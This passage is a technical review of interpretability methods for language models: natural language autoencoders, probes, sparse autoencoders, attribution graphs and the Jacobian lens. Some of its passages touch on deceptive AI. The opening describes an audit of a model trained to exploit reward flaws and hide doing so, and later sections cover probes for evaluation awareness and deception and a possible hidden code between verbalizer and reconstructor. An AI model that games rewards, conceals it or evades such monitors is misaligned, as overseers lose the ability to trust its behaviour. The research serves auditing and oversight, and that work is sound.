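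In an audit of a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it did so, agents with an NLA found the root cause without access to the training data. But the NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so some of what it wrote may have come from knowledge in its own weights rather than from the activation.

### What a good reconstruction proves

A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information for the reconstructor to recover much of the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can do this while describing the activation wrongly. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found many such sentences. In four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, between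 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet a second model that read only the descriptions answered classification questions about the text with 79% to 86% accuracy. For a text that gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart, the description correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but gave several wrong ones.

These figures need careful interpretation because the source text is not the same as the activation. A claim about the model's prediction of upcoming text could be true of the activation even if nothing in the source text supports it.

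More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They also found that an informative description can go unrewarded. If a description narrows an activation down to two opposite directions, the reconstructor's best single prediction is no better on average than it was without that information, so the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

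Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced individual claims in a description with false alternatives and found that the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. That figure is a lower bound, since the test also missed most of the topics that the activations were known to contain. Paraphrasing a description did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the description's gist.

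*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result. With the reconstructor as the judge, an activation's own description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat a version of itself with one claim changed to a falsehood in only 60% of 35 comparisons, which is within the range of chance.

More worryingly, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can use. Dingeto observed this in small artificial settings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Denamganaï found little sign of it in NLAs for real models, because rewording the descriptions hardly affected reconstruction.

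The verbalizer sometimes gets specific details right. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They gave the verbalizer the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and those of its original, and recovered the word for most of the models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to put more trust in themes, and in claims that recur at several tokens, than in isolated details.

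### Probes that learn the format

Every method in this family depends on its training data, and a probe will use any difference between the labelled groups. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model is processing a test or a request from a real user. When the researchers rewrote real requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, a probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. Training on data in which format and context varied independently fixed the problem. A probe for deception would need the same precaution.

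A prompt's format may also influence NLA descriptions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the descriptions mentioned evaluation less often. But in their published example, the rewrite also turned a multiple-choice question into a casual message, so the change of format could explain part of the drop.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. The probes reached 100% accuracy, but fell to chance after the researchers removed information about the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They conclude that the probes detected format. But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing all information about the benchmark would bring the probes down to chance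 even if the model represented types of reasoning. The experiment shows that the 100% accuracy was no evidence for such a representation, but it doesn't rule one out.

### Features that follow vocabulary

Dictionary features can be tied to the words in their training data. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small SAE on GPT-2 activations from the name task, using 16 names, and found at least one feature for each name. On eight new names, GPT-2 still answered every prompt correctly, but none of the ten most selective features was the most active for any of them. Three other features were the most active instead, including one for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. This result was likely for a dictionary trained on 2,000 prompts with so few names, and a larger one might generalise better.

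Munigety also reworded the sentence around the familiar names. The features still fired reliably, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. A feature can therefore still detect a name reliably while contributing much less to the answer.

### Very large activations

Some transformers produce a few extremely large values at certain positions, which researchers call massive activations. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction because of them. An SAE can then report an excellent reconstruction by getting that direction right. If the direction holds a share s of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then:

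unexplained share of everything else ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − s)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the remaining variance, outside that direction, unexplained.

The large direction also distorts how ablation ranks features. A TopK dictionary can build this direction from one feature, or from several that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Different training runs produce different combinations. Removing one feature from such a combination upsets the cancellation and damages the output, so ablation ranks that feature as important. In five of the ten models, 44 to 48 of the 50 features ranked highest had no close match in a second dictionary trained from another random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

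To address this, Delisle and Tan remove the large direction before training the dictionary and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalizing the size of the coefficients, as the older loss does, also largely solved the problem in GPT-2. Across whole dictionaries, though, the share of features with a match stayed between 44% and 68%, so many features still depend on the random start.

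## Jacobian methods that link features to later layers and to words

Probes and dictionary features describe what an activation contains, but not how that content affects later computation. A Jacobian can show this effect, since it is the matrix of rates at which one vector in the network changes with an earlier one. Some methods therefore use activations to identify the content and derivatives to trace its effects. Attribution graphs connect features to features in later layers, and the Jacobian lens connects activations to words.

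### Attribution graphs

The nodes of an attribution graph are the dictionary features active on one prompt, and its edges show how strongly each feature affects later ones. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes all the edges between two neighbouring layers as one product of matrices:

W = EJD

The matrices act from right to left:

- D is the decoder of the earlier layer's SAE. Its columns are the feature directions, so it turns a change in coefficients into a change in the activation.
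- J is the Jacobian of the transformer block between the two layers, computed on this prompt. It turns a change in the earlier activation into a change in the later one.
- E is the encoder of the later layer's SAE. It turns that change into changes in encoder scores, the numbers from which the SAE decides which features to keep.

The entry in row j and column i of W is the derivative of later feature j's score with respect to earlier feature i's coefficient. If the entry is 0.2 and feature i has a coefficient of 2, zeroing feature i should lower feature j's score by about 0.4. This product of entry and coefficient is an attribution in the usual sense, because the entry comes from the gradient and the coefficient from the activation.

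Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, builds such graphs across a whole model. It holds the attention weights and the scaling in layer normalization at the values they had on the prompt, which makes the path from one feature to the next linear. The graph therefore leaves out any effect a feature has by changing which positions an attention head attends to. Li's J is the full derivative of the block at one token position, with the other positions held fixed.

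### Features that enter or leave the selection

The derivative describes how the encoder scores change, but a TopK SAE then keeps only the k highest scores, so a small change in scores can switch a feature on or off. Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and a researcher zeroes an earlier feature whose coefficient is 2. That feature's entries in W are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 for later features A, B and C.

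| Later feature | Score before | Predicted score after | Coefficient before | Coefficient after, usual graph | Coefficient after, selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| C | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |

The usual graph keeps the original selection, so it doesn't show that C has replaced B. No score changes by more than 0.4, but two coefficients change by about 3.

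Li measured how often this happens in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. Zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a feature's coefficient by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. When zeroing changed the selection, the features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in coefficients.

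Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, selected or not, and then applies TopK again. On one Pythia-70M pair, the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is exact and predicting no change scores 1. For a pair of SAEs that used the older ReLU rule, the usual graph already had an error of only 0.075, because coefficients cross zero gradually under that rule. Most of the usual graph's error therefore comes from how TopK selects features.

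Better coefficients did not give better predictions of the model's output. Li wrote each graph's predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M on a subject–verb agreement task and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. The usual graph was off by 0.146 on average and the margin graph by 0.285, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

In the table's example, when C replaces B, the decoder removes 3 units of B's direction and adds 3.1 units of C's. If the feature directions are at right angles, the reconstruction moves by 4.3, even though the activation may hardly have moved. The reconstruction error must then change in the opposite direction to make up the difference. Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so nothing offset the change in the reconstruction. In the public TopK pairs, the entering and leaving features typically changed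 the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation changed.

These jumps are therefore mostly a property of the dictionary, and the better graph depends on the question. The margin graph is better for finding which features an intervention will switch on or off, while the usual graph predicted the output better, at least on this one task and pair of layers. For a handful of interventions, neither graph saves time over recomputing the coefficients exactly. For 48 interventions at one position, an A100 processor took 2.93 milliseconds to do the exact computation and 10.3 milliseconds to build and apply the margin graph.

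Predictions across two blocks have the same problem if they pass through a dictionary between the blocks. Converting the change into features after the first block and back before the second gave errors of 0.884 with the usual graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. A single derivative through both blocks, with the dictionary applied only at the end, had an error of 0.053.

The cutoff also makes graphs from different dictionaries look more different than they are. Li trained SAEs from several random starts and rewrote one dictionary's graph in terms of another's features. This reproduced 85% of the graph's squared size with all of the second dictionary's features, but only 47% with just its selected features. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop.

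### Exact linear maps for a single input

An attribution graph estimates the effects of changes. Other researchers have looked for a linear map that exactly reproduces a model's output on one input. A ReLU network with no constant terms has such a map. The input determines which units are on, and once those are fixed, the network is linear, so the Jacobian at that input times the input equals the output.

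Transformers contain other nonlinear functions, but many of these multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. One common example is the activation function x × sigmoid(x). If the sigmoid factor is treated as a constant, the derivative is sigmoid(x), and multiplying it by x gives the exact output. Doing the same for attention and normalization gives a "detached Jacobian", which reproduces the full network's output when multiplied by the input. Researchers have computed it for models as large as Qwen 3 14B.

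However, a detached map that reproduces one output exactly may not accurately predict the output when the input changes. At x = 1, the factor and the output are both 0.731. Raising x to 2 gives a true output of 1.762. The detached map predicts 1.462, while the ordinary derivative, which accounts for the change in the factor, predicts 1.659. The detached map is better for dividing up the output the model produced, but here it is worse for estimating the effect of an intervention. A researcher also has to compute a new map for every input.

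### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses one map per layer for all prompts, at the expense of exactness on any particular prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens extends the logit lens, an older technique that multiplies a middle-layer activation by W_U, the matrix that normally converts the final vector into logits. The logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in the middle layers as in the last one, which is roughly true of late layers but often false of earlier ones.

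The J-lens first translates the activation into the last layer's directions. Let h be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. If a researcher adds a small vector δ to h, the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′ changes by approximately:

change at t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

Multiplying this by W_U gives the approximate change in the logits. The Jacobian in brackets depends on the prompt and on both positions, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over all of them:

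J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ from t onwards

They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to training data. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model studied, they took the derivatives at the second-to-last layer because the last one added noise.) To read an activation, they apply the averaged matrix and then the model's usual final steps:

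lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The result is a ranked list of words. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens. Computing J_ℓ takes one backward pass per prompt for each entry of the output vector, but this only has to be done once per model. After that, each reading takes little more than a matrix multiplication. Averaging the Jacobian over as few as 10 prompts gave better results than the logit lens.

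Each word also has its own direction at each layer. If u is the word's row in W_U, the word's direction is v = J_ℓᵀu, and apart from the normalization its score is v · h. The score has the same form as a linear probe, except that the weights come from derivatives instead of labelled examples. It is also gradient times activation, but with the gradient averaged over other prompts, so it can be high even if the word's logit on the current prompt would hardly respond to a change in h. The lens also applies a derivative to the whole activation, and linear estimates are often inaccurate for changes that large.

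### What the average keeps and loses

Suppose that a direction in the activations represents France, and that a small push along it has these effects on the logits of four words:

| What the text calls for | "France" | "Paris" | "French" | "Europe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The language | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The continent | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| The country itself | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
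| Average | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On three of the four prompts, the push mainly promotes some other word, but the average ranks "France" first because it is the only word promoted on all four. The average gives the direction a sensible name, a word the model tends to promote when this content is present, but it does not show what the model will do with the content on a particular prompt. A researcher who wants to know whether France is leading to "Paris" on one prompt needs the Jacobian for that prompt, or an intervention.

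The effects of some directions cancel out in the average. If pushing along a direction raises the logit of "good" by 1 in sincere text and lowers it by 1 in sarcastic text, and the two kinds of text are equally common, the average effect is zero even though the direction changes the logit on every prompt.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, describe this selection exactly. For a direction v of length 1, the length of J_ℓv is the product of three quantities:

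‖J_ℓv‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

The first, a, is the average size of the response to a push along v. The lag coherence, ρ_τ, is close to 1 if the response is similar at successive later positions and falls if the responses cancel. The context coherence, ρ_c, measures the same similarity across prompts, so it would be zero for the "good" direction if the direction had only that effect. The lens therefore gives more weight to lasting content, such as the topic of a document, than to fast-changing content, such as the part of speech of the next word. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants that weight the positions differently to bring out fast-changing content.

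None of the three quantities measures how much of the activation's variance lies along v, so the lens can pick out directions that carry very little variance. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from about 25 word directions and explained at most 10% of the variance. They use the term "J-space" for the vectors that a small set of word directions can rebuild. Ostrow and colleagues tested their predictions only on an idealised predictor and small two-layer transformers trained to track hidden states. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order in almost every training run.

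### Swapping one word direction for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swap the amounts of two words in an activation:

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V has the two word directions as its columns. Multiplying the activation h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two coefficients that best rebuild h from those directions, allowing for any overlap between them. If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant", the swap leaves it with 0.5 and 3, and leaves the part at right angles to both directions unchanged. The researchers make the swap at every token position, over a range of layers, and let the model continue.

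One test used prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping the intermediate concept produced the new concept's answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

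In a second test, Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the model uses the same direction to answer different questions. They made the same swap, for example from France to China, in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. Across sixteen question types involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps (40%) produced the answer that matched the new concept, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Country swaps worked best and number swaps worst. Failures were concentrated where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, so the model may represent small numbers in some other way.

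*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated these tests on a Qwen model and found success rates of 52% for intermediate steps and 42% for the 192 swaps. The paper also studied two models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. In these models, swapping the item a model had been told to think of brought the new one into the top five answers in 80% and 98% of trials. Swaps of intermediate steps succeeded in only 29% and 6%, so a model's reasoning may not depend on a direction that controls what it reports.

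Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with an activation-based method. They built a simple probe for each intermediate concept by averaging the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They then split each probe direction into a combination of up to 25 word directions and a remainder. The word directions typically explained 10% to 15% of the probe direction's variance. Over 90 prompts, swapping along the word directions changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they also held the concept's word directions at their original values, so that the remainder could not act through them. Most of what the probe picked up therefore had little influence on the answer, although some of it may have mattered for other tasks.

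### Words that appear without being used

A word in the readout can be irrelevant to what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and set it different tasks. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but had no effect when the model had to continue the passage or notice a French sentence inserted into it. For the last two tasks, the model must have relied on a representation of Spanish other than the one the lens reads.

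A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, it broke lines in roughly the right places, but numbers hardly ever appeared in the readout. When it was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The evidence is thin (eight passages for the language test and eleven for line widths), but the differences were large.

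Removing the ten most active word directions at every position had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers kept the directions for words the model was likely to say next, to avoid simply blocking its answer. When they removed directions over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero, but multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that these directions serve flexible reasoning, while more automatic processing can bypass them. They acknowledge that they can't predict which kind of processing a new task will use. This uncertainty also limits how much the lens can contribute to alignment audits, where Anthropic has begun to use it.

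### One token per concept

The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, one for each token in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, can therefore appear only as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. A concept with no common name may not appear. The list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts are related, so a reader can't tell from it whether "spider", "legs" and "eight" belong to one thought or several.

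Gurnee and colleagues extend the method to phrases and expect others to improve on this extension. One of their results suggests that the word directions only approximate what the model uses. In some middle layers, the next MLP block amplified certain SAE features even more than it amplified the word directions. These were the features whose readouts were most concentrated on a few words.

The tokenizer also affects what the lens can show. Many Chinese tokens stand for whole phrases, and in a Qwen model the lens showed tokens for "what does it mean" at ambiguous points, such as after a line that might be prose or verse. Steering the model away from these tokens made it worse at working out the context. This finding is preliminary. Few English tokens carry that much meaning, so the lens might not show the same state in a model with a mostly English vocabulary.

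### Noise in the early layers

The readouts make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers. Those layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian may be too inaccurate so far from the output. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

They did find evidence, without using the lens, that something changes at about that depth. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and measured how close the resulting activation was to the one each country produces alone. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was close to one country's activation or the other's. But this does not show that the earlier layers lack content that could be put into words.

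*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to the other explanation. In Qwen3-8B, the error of the linear approximation grew with the layer's distance from the output. If that explanation is right, a blank or garbled readout from an early layer is weak evidence of what the layer contains.

### Averaging over unlike positions

Ostrow and colleagues show that in four open models the averaged Jacobian does not resemble the individual Jacobians. Yan and colleagues defend the average by proving that if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the averaged Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the model's average future state. Ostrow and colleagues reply that real activations are far from Gaussian, partly because of massive activations.

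The tuned lens, a linear readout trained to match the model's next-token predictions, behaves very differently from the J-lens. On a question about the colour of a planet, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from early on. Training lets the tuned lens use any correlation with the next token, and activations that represent Mars on such a prompt usually lead to "red". The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of slightly increasing the Mars direction, averaged over prompts where the colour mostly doesn't matter. The comparison only partly settles the dispute, because the tuned lens learns to predict the next token rather than the average future state.

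Yan and colleagues also tried to improve the average. A small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's total squared size, so they kept only the largest 20% and treated the rest as noise. Their score counts the combinations of layer and position at which the right intermediate concept is among the top ten words. Averaged over six tasks, the score rose from 18.71 to 22.14, but keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.45. The gain came mainly from translation and a few other tasks, and the score fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35, on questions with several reasoning steps. The score also rises when a lens shows a concept in more places, whether or not the model uses it there.

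Another approach, the J++-lens in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately for each cluster, and gives each average its own positive or negative weight. This preserves some differences between contexts that a single average would remove.

### An outside review

An outside researcher invited by Anthropic to review the work found the swaps good evidence that models store intermediate results in consistent directions, but considered a simpler explanation. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city". Swapping France for China would then push the answer directly towards "Beijing", without the model using France as an intermediate step.

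Gurnee and colleagues tested a version of this idea by swapping either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which would be unlikely if they worked only by changing the answer. The reviewer's team reproduced the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts and found broadly similar behaviour, but on some prompts the two kinds of swap worked about equally well. Swaps of the intermediate concept may therefore work only by changing the answer on individual prompts, even though this explanation fails for the whole set.

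The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Errors in a word direction probably matter more for interventions than for reading, because a swap leaves part of the old concept in place and adds whatever else the new direction contains.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

In an independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, the two were practically level, with median ranks of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 did not help, though both samples are small.

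These counts come from a test of how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens is not designed to predict that token, and Gurnee and colleagues report that it was also the worst of the three lenses at doing so in Sonnet 4.5. They consider this an advantage because a lens that predicts the output tends to hide the steps before it. Their own tests score how well a lens recovers an unstated intermediate concept, and there the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets of prompts. The GPT-2 experiment included no such test, so its main result does not contradict theirs.

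A second measurement on GPT-2 gives stronger evidence against the J-lens. Because the J-lens averages over effects on later positions, one might expect it to predict the next five tokens better than the logit lens does. In the small model, it gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. In the medium model, the gap was smaller but grew with distance, from a factor of about 140 for the first token to more than 1,000 for the fifth. This test still scores the words that actually follow, many of them commas and other filler, rather than the concepts behind them. But it does show that the J-lens predicts upcoming text poorly in these two models, where the logit lens works unusually well.

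The very large activations that GPT-2 produces at certain positions may be part of the problem. Leaving the first 32 positions out of the average improved the typical rank of the right token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but this was still far worse than the logit lens. In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first few positions made no meaningful difference.

On larger models, the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens can also be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts on which Minerva-7B seemed to have a word available internally but suppressed it in the output. In the layers where the J-lens should work best, the J-lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21. Without an independent check for suppression, we can't tell whether the four extra prompts are real cases or false positives.

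## Why a probe and a gradient can disagree when both are correct

A probe and a gradient can give different answers about the same feature even if both measurements are accurate. A probe summarises how activations and outputs vary together across a set of prompts, while a gradient describes how the output changes on one prompt when one activation changes and the others in that layer stay the same. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) derive an exact formula for the gap between the two and measure it in four language models.

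They compare two predictions of what an edit to the activations will do, where the edit might steer along a feature's direction or set the feature to zero. Let H be the activations, F(H) the output (here the log-probability of the right answer) and Δ the edit. The gradient-based prediction is the attribution, averaged over prompts:

α = average of Δ · ∇F(H)

The other prediction comes from a probe. Here the probe is a linear regression that predicts the model's output from one feature's score, not a classifier for a labelled concept. If β is the slope of the regression line and the edit changes the score by u on average, then:

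ρ = β × u

This probe's prediction has the same units as the attribution. Rescaling the correlation between the score and the output gives the same slope, so the comparison also applies when researchers choose features by correlation.

### Directions the data never vary in

Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are equal on every prompt, so H = (X, X), and the output is the second coordinate. A probe that predicts the output from the first coordinate has a slope of 1. If a researcher adds 1 to the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the probe predicts that the output will rise by 1, but the output doesn't change, as the gradient predicts. The probe is still correct about the unmodified activations, where the first coordinate equals the output.

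More data of the same kind would not correct the prediction. For any number t, the function x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂) gives the same output as x₂ whenever the two coordinates are equal. But adding 1 to the first coordinate changes its output by t. So the data are as consistent with an effect of 1 or −5 as with the true effect of 0.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let V contain every direction in which the observed activations differ from one another, along with all combinations of those directions. Take one observed activation x₁ and any vector ζ at right angles to V, and define:

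F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero at every observed activation, so F_ζ and F produce the same outputs there and have the same correlations and probe slopes. But their gradients differ by ζ everywhere. The predicted and actual effects of the average edit ū therefore both differ by ū · ζ between the two functions. Unless ū lies within V, we can choose ζ to make the effect any number.

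This result depends on which response functions are allowed. Guo and colleagues assume that adding any linear function to an allowed function gives another allowed function. They also require continuous derivatives and limit how fast the functions can grow. Limiting the functions' steepness would narrow the range of possible effects, but limiting their curvature would not, because adding a linear function leaves the curvature unchanged. When a researcher has the network's weights, only one function is possible, and a backward pass gives its gradient. The theorem therefore restricts what anyone can learn from recorded activations and outputs alone.

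The condition on ū usually holds in practice. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and token length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so the differences within a group covered at most 10 directions, while the activation at a single position had 768 to 4,096 entries. For the median feature, more than 99.9% of the length of the steering edit lay outside the observed directions, largely because the groups were small. If prompts varied in every direction, no suitable ζ would exist and the argument would not apply.

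### Three sources of the gap

Even with data that vary in every direction, a regression slope need not equal an average gradient. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap is always the sum of three terms:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

They give a small example of each term, in which the other two are zero.

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction (ρ) | Attribution (α) | Nonzero term |
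|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | Stein residual: −2 |
| (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | Omitted-variable term: 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Edit–gradient covariance: −0.5 |

The Stein residual compares the slope fitted across prompts with the model's average local sensitivity. In the x³ example, a line through the two data points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The residual is zero if the output is linear or the activations are Gaussian. Sparse features are far from Gaussian because they are inactive most of the time.

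The omitted-variable term depends on how the coordinates that vary with the probe's score differ from those the edit changes. Feature splitting and absorption can contribute to this term by spreading a concept over several features that vary together. Token positions can also contribute, because a probe may read only the last position while an ablation removes the feature at every position where it is active.

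The edit–gradient covariance is nonzero when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity. Ablation makes a large edit where a feature is strongly active and none where it is inactive. In the example with x²/4, the edit is −2 on the prompt where the slope is 1, and 0 on the prompt where the slope is 0. The average product of edit and slope is −1, while the product of their averages is −0.5, so the covariance is −0.5. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

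The attribution is not always closer than the probe to the true effect of an ablation. In that last example, setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 1 on one prompt and by nothing on the other, for an average change of −0.5. The probe predicts exactly this change because its line passes through the outputs at 0 and 2, the activations after and before the ablation. The attribution is twice as large because the curve flattens as the activation falls to zero. The formula measures the probe's distance from a first-order estimate, which can itself differ from the true effect.

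### A classifier's weights and the pattern it detects

The omitted-variable term builds on an older distinction from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter from a pattern. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In the earlier two-microphone example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

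A filter can put its largest weight on a channel that contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues describe a case in which the first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because this cancels much of the noise. Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

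To turn the filter w of a single probe into its pattern a, they multiply it by Σ, the covariance matrix of the measurements, and divide by the variance of the probe's score:

a = Σw / variance of (w · x)

In this case, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), so it correctly leaves out the second channel. For the probe on H = (X, X), the filter is (1, 0) and the pattern is (1, 1). Moving the activation along the pattern raises the output by 1, as the probe predicts, but the researcher's edit follows the filter and leaves the output unchanged. Steering along a probe's weights therefore differs from steering along its pattern. For a least-squares probe with two classes, the pattern points along the difference between the class averages, a direction researchers often use for steering.

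Haufe and colleagues suggest that surgeons might use methods that recover patterns to decide where it is safe to cut. A pattern alone is not enough for this, because the brain may not use a signal everywhere it is present, just as the output in the two-coordinate case does not depend on the first coordinate.

### Results on four models

Guo and colleagues tested one sparse autoencoder in each of four models, on eleven tasks that included factual recall, arithmetic and the name task. They selected features with FDFI, a statistical method that uses only recorded activations and outputs to rank features by their importance for predicting the output. They then used separate prompts to measure the selected features' effects.

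| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution as a share of the probe's slope (median) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Ablations with the right sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations with the right sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
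| Correlation with the true effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The attribution was typically only a few percent of the probe's slope. Because the groups of prompts were so small, noise in the slopes could produce a small ratio even if the true values were equal. Guo and colleagues simulated this and found that noise alone would give median ratios of 7% to 23%. All 20,000 simulated medians for each model were above the observed one, so noise doesn't explain the whole gap. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were both large, with typical sizes between 41% and 92% of the slope.

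The probe predicted the correct sign less than half the time, partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last position of the prompt, so it predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there, even if the feature was active earlier. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the features had a meaningful attribution but a probe prediction of zero or almost zero.

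Probes that averaged a feature over all positions nearly eliminated these cases, but their predictions were still typically 3 to 18 times as large as the attribution, and had the opposite sign for 16% to 54% of features.

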